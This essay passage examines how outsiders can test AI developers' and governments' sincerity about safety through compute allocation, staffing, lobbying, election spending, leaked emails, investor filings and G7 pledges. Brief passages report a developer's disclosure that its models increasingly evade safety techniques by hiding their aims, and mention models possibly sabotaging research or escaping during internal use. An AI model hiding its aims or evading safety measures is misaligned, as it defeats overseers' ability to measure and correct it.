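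If a company drops a promise because its rivals would not match it, it should want a law that requires them to. Soon after the rewrite, Williams and Freund thought Anthropic's efforts fell short of what its own reasoning called for. In June it proposed obligations for all large developers, itself included, and Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reported its plan to bring governments and rivals together to study a coordinated slowdown. Amodei's November outline is stronger evidence, because a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would restrict Anthropic more than its own 14-day wait does. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. How much these proposals count as evidence depends on whether the company's lobbyists ask legislators for the same things.

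Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic should also try to do at least as much as it recommends for everyone. It could do some of this without giving up its lead. Williams and Freund suggest that it could promise a minimum budget or number of staff for its roadmap goals, or require the board to approve the release of its most capable models. The race argument explains why a company might refuse to stop alone, but not why it would refuse a promise that would barely slow it down.

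## Follow the money, computing power and staff

Williams and Freund's idea of a minimum safety budget would give outsiders something to measure. A company has to rank its aims when it divides limited resources, and a chip running a safety experiment can't train the next product at the same time.

For the leading developers, computing power is a better guide to priorities than cash. Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as showing that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. It had also committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power, and he expects it to need more. Such a company could double its safety researchers' salaries with little effect on its finances, but its product teams would notice losing a tenth of their chips.

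### Why a safety budget can mislead

Much safety work also improves the product. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training steers the model toward the ones they prefer. This helps make AI do what people intend, but it also makes chatbots more useful, so a company with no interest in safety would pay for it too.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a strict rule for such cases: work that makes models more capable counts as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety. The rule was designed to verify an industry slowdown, but it is also useful for judging sincerity because it excludes work that an indifferent company would have funded anyway. It undercounts safety work, since some valuable safety research has commercial uses.

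Safety staff are hard to count when an engineer builds tests for both the safety team and the product team. A company can also relabel people. If it moves its spam and fraud specialists into a new "safety" division, its safety headcount may double even though their work hasn't changed.

Even an honest total means little without a denominator. Dean and Larsen give an invented example of a company that uses 64% of its computing power to make models more capable, 4% on other research, 4% on filters that catch misuse, and the rest mostly on serving customers. If the other research is all about safety, the company could truthfully report three different figures:

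- 4% of its computing power goes to safety research.
- 6% of its research computing power goes to safety (4 ÷ 68).
- 8% of its computing power goes to safety, counting the filters.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI warned in *Introducing Superalignment* that superintelligence could lead to human extinction, and announced a team to solve the problem of controlling it within four years. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team. OpenAI said it was dedicating 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the effort. Further down, it added that it would do this "over the next four years" and that it expected many teams to contribute.

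Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team, which by then had about 25 other members. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never received close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. The company set computing budgets every quarter, and its leaders routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips between budgets. The team did publish experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

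In a 2026 New Yorker investigation, quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #16*, four people who worked on the team or closely with it said that it got only 1% to 2% of the company's compute. One researcher said most of this was on the oldest machines, with the worst chips. Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, who told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

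OpenAI did not comment for Kahn's article. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, responded to Leike's public criticism. They thanked him and wrote that OpenAI's safety work had to keep improving as its models became more consequential. They wanted more emphasis on testing models in development and less on theoretical work about future ones. In 2026 the company disputed the researchers' belief that it had reserved better hardware for work that made money.

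Most of the sources are anonymous, and the two investigations may have relied on some of the same people. But Leike said publicly that his team had struggled for compute, and neither Kahn nor the New Yorker appears to have found anyone who said the team got its 20%.

### What the 20% could have meant

One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% every year for four years, or 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth. All of these are percentages of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which was a fixed amount, while the company's total compute kept growing.

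Suppose the stock was 100 units and OpenAI's total doubled every year, from 100 units in the first year to 800 in the fourth. The table shows what share of each year's total the team would have received.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
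| 1 unit a year, then 17 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% | 1.3% |

Many people took the pledge to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, for example, described the team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". That would have been 300 units over the four years, 15 times the 20 units in the two weaker readings. The doubling is an invented figure, but OpenAI was growing fast. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, a larger share than a year earlier.

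The New Yorker's figure is also a percentage of the company's total compute, not of the 2023 stock. If the total had doubled by the period the sources described, 1% to 2% of it would be 2 to 4 units, which is far below 20 and somewhat below 5, but more than the back-loaded reading required in the first year. So OpenAI could argue that it had not yet broken its promise when it disbanded the team. The four years end in July 2027, and in this example the company could still supply all 20 units by then with 2.5% of its fourth-year compute. It could also count work by other teams, because it promised the compute to the problem, not only to Leike's group. Outsiders could check whether OpenAI is keeping the promise if it published how much compute it has used on the problem since 2023.

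Few of the people who joined or stayed because of the pledge would have accepted a reading that let OpenAI deliver most of it late. Leike told the New Yorker that the pledge was "a pretty effective retention tool", so OpenAI benefited straight away, whatever it delivered later.

The timing of the shortage is some evidence of whether OpenAI ever meant the promise. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to fire Altman and Altman returned within days. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its chips. That is consistent with OpenAI having meant the promise when it made it. Another source said the team had been short of chips from the start, which is what we would expect if the company never planned to deliver. Murati's reported remark also suggests this,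 although she may have been giving her own opinion rather than describing what Altman and Sutskever thought when they announced the pledge.

The New Yorker also reported that Altman had earlier talked about endowing a prize, then argued for an in-house team instead. OpenAI could not have recovered prize money once it was paid to outsiders. An internal allocation is made in stages, and OpenAI could reconsider it every three months.

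### When a company closes a safety team

Closing a team is weaker evidence than it looks, because the work may continue elsewhere. OpenAI reassigned the remaining Superalignment staff within the company. In 2026 it gave the Future of Life Institute a list of eight safety subteams and projects, including one called "Automating Alignment". The Superalignment team's main goal had been to build an automated alignment researcher, so at least that goal seems to have survived.

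Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker investigation, by contrast, describes OpenAI as having closed most of its safety teams. It reports that when the magazine asked to speak with researchers working on existential safety, a company representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing." The representative may have been badly informed. But a list of team names can't settle the matter, because it doesn't show whether a subteam has two people or thirty.

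Headcounts are more useful. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in August 2024 that about 16 people there still worked on the safety of human-level AI, down from roughly 30. That October, the company disbanded a separate group that had advised it on whether it and the world were ready for such AI. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to generative AI, where they could in principle have had more influence over products. After any such reorganization, an outsider should ask what the staff were working on six months later, whom they reported to, and whether they kept their computing budget.

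### What the companies disclose

Anthropic has published the best recent figure, an estimate that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute between July 13 and July 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research and development carried out by AI used about 12%. The 6% excludes the compute that serves customers, so safety's share of the company's total compute must be smaller unless Anthropic also does a lot of safety work outside research. The week may also be atypical, since a single large training run can change the proportions.

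The Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), relays Anthropic's warning that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the share of compute doesn't measure the whole effort. This is reasonable, because a researcher who studies how a small model deceives its users may need more time and very few chips. But it makes the missing staff figures more important. The article gives one indication of how much human attention Anthropic gives to oversight. Each week its monitoring systems flag about 100,000 records of its AI agents' work for further checks and pass about 50 of them to people.

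There is no agreed figure for how much a worried company should spend, so 6% can't by itself distinguish sincere concern from signaling. Publishing it counts slightly in Anthropic's favor, because the number isn't especially flattering and may lead people to ask why it isn't higher. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that outside evaluators will monitor such figures from inside the company, which would make later figures more credible.

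Staff numbers are scarcer. The Future of Life Institute asked companies in a survey how many full-time technical staff worked mainly on safety research, counting each person once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers, and Google DeepMind's published answers don't include a number. Z.ai reported "10+" and described the team's job as immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks. xAI did not answer the survey, and the institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

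Published research is easier to see than staffing. In December 2025, OpenAI started a blog for alignment work in progress, and Anthropic already had one. But counting papers gives a short note the same weight as a major experiment, and a company may withhold safety research that would help attackers. To judge a company's priorities, it is more useful to know whether a finding changed how the company trained or released a model.

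Financial filings give limited information about spending on AI safety. US rules require publicly traded companies to report their research and development spending, but not to list safety research separately. Alphabet's and Meta's totals also cover work as varied as advertising software and headsets, so outsiders can't use them to work out what Google DeepMind or Meta's AI laboratory spends on safety.

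Charities have to disclose more about their grants. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about 26% of OpenAI, has committed $25 billion to curing disease and "AI resilience". In March 2026, it promised to invest at least $1 billion of this within a year. Its annual tax returns should eventually let outsiders check much of this, but they will still have to decide what counts as safety, because the foundation counts a youth AI safety institute as resilience, alongside independent testing and basic safety research.

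OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute created to fund independent research. The company says its grant helped make the fund one of the largest of its kind. According to The New Yorker, the compute OpenAI promised in 2023 was potentially worth more than a billion dollars, which would make the grant less than 1% of that. Although the sum is large for the researchers who receive it, only the company's sacrifice, which is tiny, bears on its sincerity.

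### Can the safety staff stop a release?

A large safety team may have no effect on what a company releases. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the risks of new models, but the company's leaders can override it. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release without the executives' agreement. It also found no procedure at xAI connecting a breached safety threshold to release decisions.

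Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors, but the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026). Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and thinks the trust looks suited to governing a company but not to AI safety. Replacing directors is also a slow way to stop a release that is only a week away.

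Timing also limits what safety staff can do. OpenAI told the institute that outside safety tests of its latest model finished after the model was already in broad use inside the company. The tests could still have delayed the public release, but they came too late to prevent harm from internal use, when a model might sabotage research or try to escape.

Safety reviews have failed before because they lacked authority. The New Yorker reported that Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a required safety review, and that Altman did not mention this to OpenAI's board during hours of briefings. A board member heard about it from an employee as she left a meeting.

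Companies have also delayed models. OpenAI held back Astra in August 2026, and Anthropic postponed training its next model that November. In both cases the company's leaders announced the decision, and outsiders don't know whether the safety staff could have forced the delay if the leaders had disagreed. The best evidence that safety staff have authority would be a case in which they blocked a release that executives wanted.

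Such a conflict may be close. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Axios reported in November that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees now doubt that it would be safe to release their companies' strongest models, and that some question whether to train new ones at all. If either company releases these models soon, outsiders should ask what changed the employees' minds, or who overruled them.

### Ratios to ask for

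An outsider who can question a company should ask for ratios, and for the same ratios every year.

| Ratio | Closest public figure |
|---|---|
| Safety compute ÷ all compute | Anthropic's 6%, for research compute in one week |
| Compute delivered ÷ compute promised | Anonymous estimates for OpenAI's Superalignment team |
| Technical safety staff ÷ all technical staff | Z.ai's "10+", with no total |
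| New safety staff ÷ all new technical staff | None known |
| Safety teams' requests for chips refused ÷ requests made | None known, though Kahn's sources said refusals were routine |
| Releases delayed by safety staff ÷ releases they reviewed | None known |

The percentage of new staff who work on safety shows when safety's share of the workforce is falling, which totals can hide. Suppose a company doubles its safety staff from 50 to 100 while its technical staff grows from 500 to 2,000. It can announce that it doubled its investment in safety, but safety's share of technical staff has halved from 10% to 5%, and only 50 of the 1,500 new people (3.3%) work on it.

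The refusal rate needs to be compared with the product teams' rate, because everyone's requests may be refused when chips are short. The delay ratio needs some detail about each case. A company with no delays in twenty reviews may have had twenty safe models or a powerless safety team. A company that wanted a better score could also count trivial postponements as delays.

Dean and Larsen describe how a company could make its compute figures credible. It would log every job that runs on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the results. The company would also publicly describe about 30 of the projects that it says do not advance capabilities, chosen at random with more weight given to those that use more compute. A company that had relabeled product work as safety research would risk having to describe that work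 in public. Dean and Larsen think tougher auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. If a company actually uses about 6% of its compute for safety, an error that large could hide most of a cut to that share, so auditors would need to check the safety category more closely than the rest.

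## Compare what an institution says to different audiences

A company that publishes its safety spending is addressing the public, but its executives, lobbyists and lawyers also talk to legislators, investors, judges and colleagues. Voters may like a company that asks for regulation, while investors may prefer to hear that regulation won't slow its growth. A company that cares mainly about its reputation has reason to tell each group what it wants to hear. Sincere companies also change their emphasis between audiences, so a difference in tone is weak evidence of insincerity. It is stronger evidence if a company praises regulation in a speech and then asks legislators to weaken it.

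### What companies ask legislators for

In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had sent European officials a paper arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, a category that carries heavy duties under the EU's AI Act. Time magazine obtained the paper through a freedom-of-information request. The two positions are compatible, since GPT-3 was much weaker than the models Altman wanted the government to license. But in May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". He may have changed his mind about licensing, or he may have found it easier to support when no bill was close to passing.

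An institution's positions on actual bills are more informative than its general support for regulation, because a bill could cost it money or restrict what it does. The table compares OpenAI and Anthropic on five measures.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Argued against treating general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves; signed the 2025 code of practice | Signed the 2025 code of practice |
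| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Opposed it | Asked for weaker enforcement, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs |
| Ten-year federal ban on state AI laws (failed in 2025) | Had asked the White House for relief from state laws | Opposed it |
| California's SB 53 (passed in 2025) | Did not endorse it; asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European rules | Endorsed it |
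| New York's RAISE Act (signed in 2025) | Supported the final version | Supported the final version, after a co-founder had criticized an earlier one |

SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors. OpenAI objected that Congress, not the states, should regulate frontier AI. A company that gives this reason should ask Congress for something equally strict. In March 2025 OpenAI instead proposed that developers work with the federal government voluntarily and that federal law override state rules. This proposal was much weaker than SB 1047, so a preference for federal law doesn't fully explain OpenAI's opposition.

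Anthropic asked California to remove a proposed new agency from SB 1047, along with most penalties that would apply before a catastrophe. Legislators made many of the changes, and Anthropic then gave the bill lukewarm support. One could see this as improving a clumsy bill or weakening a strong one. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is weak evidence of concern, because that law mostly requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and Anthropic already had a framework. Its opposition to the ban on state laws is better evidence, because it antagonized a White House that wanted fewer state rules.

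Other companies' positions show why an outsider shouldn't judge a company's sincerity by its stance on one bill. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported SB 1047, yet xAI later received an F in the AI Safety Index. Meta opposed the bill and refused to sign the European code, but it has never warned of catastrophe as loudly as OpenAI or Anthropic, so its lobbying contradicts its public statements less.

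Lobbying records are of limited help because US law requires companies to report every quarter how much they spent on lobbying Congress and which bills they discussed, but not which side they took. Letters and draft bills can reveal some of these positions. For example, the draft bill that Anthropic gave to congressional offices in 2026 omitted some measures that the company supports in public, but outsiders learned this only because someone leaked the draft.

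Readers can also check what a company does once a law passes. In September 2026 the Midas Project said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including assessments of loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the group's view that this could break California's law. If the group is right, OpenAI failed to meet a requirement much less strict than the licensing Altman once proposed.

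### Election spending

Companies and their executives can also try to influence who writes the laws. In the United States they often do so through super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs opposed each other over AI in the 2026 midterms. According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), one network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, while the other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards.

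The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. Anthropic is a major backer of Public First. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, on condition that the nonprofit not use the money for elections. The condition matters less if the gift frees other donors' money for campaigning.

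*What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes Leading the Future as backed by OpenAI, but Sledge names the company's president and investors as backers, not the company itself. Donations by the president, Greg Brockman, are still evidence about OpenAI because he is one of the few people with a real say in its decisions, but they don't show what his colleagues think.

The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on the race slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42% of what they spent on all the primaries.

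OpenAI had supported the final version of the RAISE Act only six months before the primary. Brockman may have accepted that version and feared that Bores would seek a stricter law in Congress. But a legislator watching the race would have learned that writing even a moderate AI law can attract millions of dollars in opposition spending.

None of this spending was a large sacrifice. According to Stan, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, over 200 times as much. The donations therefore show which rules the donors prefer, but not how much they would give up to get them. Anthropic's support for Public First is also consistent with both conditional concern and regulatory capture.

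The totals are incomplete as well. Chenoweth reports in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026) that both sides also spent on state races. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's findings, Leading the Future moved more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules. In the general election, the network spent mostly on safe seats, where money can hardly change the result but may win future lawmakers' goodwill.

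### Emails, memos and testimony

People are usually more candid in private messages because they don't expect the public to read them. Many of OpenAI's private messages became public after Musk, a co-founder, sued the company and Altman in 2024, accusing them of abandoning its founding mission. In May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had kept to its mission.

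The earliest emails support the founders' sincerity. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 email in which Altman told Musk it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". This was an early form of the race argument, made before OpenAI existed, when Altman had no AI product to sell. In another email, which OpenAI later published, he planned bylaws under which any technology that might endanger humanity "has to get consent of the Board to be released".

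Two years later, Sutskever and another co-founder warned Musk that he could end up with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", as ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* recounts. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as people at most tasks.) They risked losing a major donor by objecting.

Altman's message in these emails was partly a sales pitch, because he was writing to a rich potential backer who was known to fear AI. Several of the founders also seem to have worried at least as much about who would control AI as about whether anyone could control it. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Musk wrote in 2016 that Google-owned DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news.

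One exchange shows OpenAI's founders adjusting a public claim to make a better impression. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk wanted a "much bigger number than $100M to avoid sounding hopeless" and suggested announcing a $1 billion commitment, which OpenAI did. He offered to cover whatever other donors didn't provide. According to a post by OpenAI, the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others, together roughly 14% of the announced amount. Although the claim was about money rather than safety, it is a reason to ask what backed the company's later announcements.

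The evidence about later conduct is less favorable. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified under oath that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Asked whether she thought he was telling the truth, she said "no". If her account is right, Altman, who had earlier wanted a board's consent for dangerous technology, misled a colleague about a safety review, though he may have misunderstood the lawyers. Murati now runs a competing company, but she would have risked prosecution by lying.

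The New Yorker investigation drew on memos by Sutskever and more than 200 pages of notes Amodei took while at OpenAI, according to Tech Brew. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the reporters' description of the documents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". These allegations are mainly about Altman's honesty, and they give outsiders a reason to discount his assurances, but a dishonest person can still be afraid of AI. Some board members read the memos as showing that Altman couldn't be trusted with humanity's future, which suggests that the people who wrote them took the danger seriously.

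Sutskever said different things to OpenAI's board and to the public. In 2023 he gave the board his memos and voted to fire Altman. When he left in May 2024, he publicly expressed confidence that the company would make AGI "both safe and beneficial" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). He may have changed his mind. But the memos put his job at risk and a polite farewell did not, so the memos are better evidence of what he believed when he wrote them.

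None of these documents shows an executive calling the danger a sales pitch, as some might if the warnings had been insincere. The documents best fit the view that the founders were really worried in 2015 and that at least one of them gave safety less priority once the company had products and rivals.

### Warnings to investors

Anthropic's warning to investors that AI could pose existential risks to humanity is weak evidence of sincerity, because securities law gives a company reason to disclose a risk whether or not its leaders worry about it. Investors can sue if a prospectus misstates or omits an important fact. If the company has described a danger that later causes losses, it can argue that buyers knew about it. Critics and Anthropic's own staff had also discussed human extinction for years, so its lawyers would have had trouble justifying an omission.

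The length of the warnings adds little evidence of sincere concern. Mills reports that Anthropic's risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus. Much of Anthropic's section concerns ordinary business problems. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) argues that a prospectus covers dangers to shareholders and that the public needs a second document about the dangers to everyone else.

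Anthropic took a milder tone with investors in its IPO filing than its leaders took elsewhere. Mowshowitz complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. The filing also called the spread of AI "one of the largest opportunities in history", according to CBS News' *Anthropic files for IPO, touting AI's ability to "improve how humans live"*. This is some evidence against the hype explanation, since a company that used talk of doom to impress investors would probably have emphasized it more here. The milder tone fits better with a company that wants to seem principled to the public and normal to shareholders, but cautious lawyers could have produced the same text.

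Some of the specific warnings are more informative. Nolan quotes Anthropic's admission that its models increasingly perform its safety research, and that misaligned behavior could undermine that work. The company also said its models had gotten better at evading some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". These details are embarrassing for a company that sells itself as careful. But Anthropic did not disclose them entirely by choice, because omitting problems it knew about would have been legally risky.

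Stronger evidence would be a statement to investors that lowers what they will pay for the shares, or a rule that binds the company later. Anthropic could tell investors how much revenue it expects to lose by delaying models for safety. It could change its charter so that a release needs approval from people who own no shares, or cut executives' pay after a serious incident. It could also set aside money for people its models harm, since it warned in the filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. If Amodei means his promise to take as long as safety requires, the company should tell shareholders in its financial forecasts to expect delays.

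### What staff say, and what they may not say

Employees see decisions that outsiders don't, so their opinions would be among the best evidence available if a company asked the right questions and published the answers. The question about Nobel-level discoveries in Anthropic's 2026 staff survey measures only how powerful employees expect AI to be. A more useful survey would ask whether they think the company would delay a profitable model that its safety team considered dangerous. An outside pollster should run it, guarantee anonymity and publish the results even if they embarrass the company.

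Resignations are easier to observe. When Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with its leaders about priorities for quite some time. His account deserves considerable weight because he had led safety work there, and several colleagues later supported his complaint about having too little computing power. But he soon joined Anthropic, so he gave up less than he would have by leaving the industry.

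Coxon criticized Anthropic when he resigned in September 2026, but The State of AI reports that he called its safety work sincere. He had reason to be harsher, and two months later he spoke to more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters, according to Nolan. A critic's admission that his targets mean well is better evidence of sincerity than a press release. The company's reply to such criticism, that it remained true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center", is weaker evidence because any developer could say the same.

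Many former employees can't speak as freely as Leike and Coxon did. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. His warnings are more credible because he was willing to take that loss, even though OpenAI then dropped the policy and let former employees keep their shares. Altman said he had not known about the threat to people's shares, but former employees later accused him in a court filing of lying about how much he knew. Anthropic had also concealed non-disparagement clauses in its own severance agreements.

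Companies can also discourage current staff from speaking. In 2026 OpenAI fired safety researchers over an alleged "breach of trust". CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that the researchers said the dismissals would make others afraid to raise concerns. A company has to be able to dismiss people who give away its secrets, so whether the dismissals were justified depends on what the researchers disclosed, to whom, and whether they had first tried to raise the matter internally. Either way, the silence of OpenAI's remaining safety staff is now weaker evidence that they have no concerns.

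SB 53 gives employees who manage catastrophic risks some protection if they report a serious danger to the authorities. As these protections become better known, a lack of complaints should become more reassuring.

### Correct for who chose the evidence

Someone selected almost every private document that outsiders have seen. OpenAI published some of the founders' emails to defend itself against Musk, and Musk's lawyers used others to attack OpenAI. Sutskever and Amodei both wrote about OpenAI and later founded rivals to it. Court records are usually more balanced than leaks because each side can demand documents from the other, but both sides still present the ones that help them.

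To see how much selection matters, suppose the staff at each of two companies write 100,000 messages in total about safety. At the sincere company, 0.1% of the messages look damning, and at the insincere one 2% do.

| | Sincere company | Insincere company |
|---|---|---|
| Damning messages in total | 100 | 2,000 |
| Damning messages in a hostile leak of the worst 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Damning messages expected in a random sample of 1,000 | 1 | 20 |

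The leak looks equally bad in both cases, so the number of damning messages in it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help tell the companies apart. A random sample would distinguish them easily, but outsiders never get one. They can instead use the content of a leaked document and the identity of its author. Twenty complaints from frustrated engineers would not be strong evidence, but a single message in which a chief executive orders staff to hide a failed safety test would be, however the leaker found it.

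Readers can also easily count the same evidence twice. *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) describes a long collection of criticisms that two watchdog groups assembled, much of which had already appeared in the press. The collection is a convenient source, but it gives someone who has read the original articles little new reason for suspicion.

Testimony from staff has similar problems. People who resign in protest are more worried than the average employee, and journalists seek them out. In a company of more than 5,000 people, a few such departures are likely even if its leaders are sincere. The employees who stay are also a biased sample. NPR estimates that Anthropic's staff hold $232 billion in shares. That averages about $44 million each, although early employees probably own much more than recent ones. Some who stay trust the company, while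 others may be waiting to sell their shares or hoping to improve things from inside.

Departure rates are more useful than individual stories. If 20% of a company's safety researchers leave in a year and 10% of its other researchers do, something is probably wrong with how it treats safety work, though a rival may have offered them better pay. Former employees could help determine which explanation is right if the company releases them from any promise not to criticize it.

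## Assess a government

An outsider can ask the same questions about a government as about a company: what it gave up, whether it kept its pledges, and whether it says the same thing to everyone. The answers are harder to interpret, partly because a government speaks for ministries that disagree. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent played down differences he had voiced between his department and the Commerce Department over selling AI chips to China. In such cases, it makes more sense to ask what the officials who control the decision think than what "the United States" believes.

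Elections also replace those officials. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. The reversal isn't evidence that the Biden administration was insincere, so each administration's sincerity should be estimated separately. A law is better evidence of sincerity than an executive order because the next president can't cancel it alone.

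Governments also speak to rival states. A ministry may warn about AI in the hope of slowing a rival down, or keep quiet about its own precautions to avoid looking weak.

A government differs from a developer mainly in that it can make rules for every company in its territory. A developer can say that stopping alone would only help its domestic rivals, but a government that settles for voluntary pledges needs a different explanation. It may lack the votes for a law or fear foreign competitors, which is the same race argument applied to countries instead of companies.

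### What followed the summit declarations

Governments gave up nothing by signing the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, but some acted on it. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute that month. The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific report on AI risks, which appeared in January 2025.

In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union, but not China, agreed to work on thresholds beyond which the risks of an AI model would be severe, with proposals due before the next summit. The statement from that summit, held in Paris in February 2025, contained no thresholds. Sixty-two countries, the European Union and the African Union accepted the statement, but the United States and Britain rejected it (Kirton, 2025, *G7 AI Governance*). Britain said the text did not deal properly with national security. Vice President JD Vance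 told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. A list of signatories would not show that Britain wanted the statement to say more about the dangers while the United States wanted it to say less.

The summits' names changed too, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Tech Policy Press' *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* describes a broader move from safety toward innovation, sovereignty and competition. The pledges of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies and the European Union, changed in the same way. Kirton counts 24 AI commitments at its 2018 summit, of which 21 (88%) dealt with risks. Of the 47 made in 2025, only eight (17%) recognized any risk. Trump was president for both summits and supported both sets of commitments,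 so a change of leader doesn't explain the American part of the shift.

When most governments were worried about AI, outsiders could learn little about any one of them from its statements of concern. What a government kept doing after the subject went out of fashion is more informative. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 but continued to fund it and to test frontier models. South Korea, which hosted the Seoul summit, passed a binding AI law in December 2024 and let it take effect in January 2026.

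### The G7's compliance scores

Every year since 1996, the G7 Research Group, a network of scholars and students based at the University of Toronto, has scored how well G7 members keep their promises. For each pledge it selects, a member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or doing the opposite of what it pledged. The group converts the average into a percentage, so +1 becomes 100%, 0 becomes 50% and −1 becomes 0%.

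Kirton reports average compliance of 92% on AI, against 78% for all subjects, and concludes that governments do at home what their leaders promise together. But the AI figure rests on four pledges, and those from 2018, 2019 and 2021 concerned job training, the exchange of research, and rallying support for a shared approach to AI. A government can keep such pledges with a training program and a few meetings. The G7 Research Group has since chosen similar pledges to score. Its *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (2025) scores one about AI and work. *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*, by van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), gives 88% each to pledges on helping small firms adopt AI and on using AI in energy systems. None of these pledges would have required a government to limit a dangerous model.

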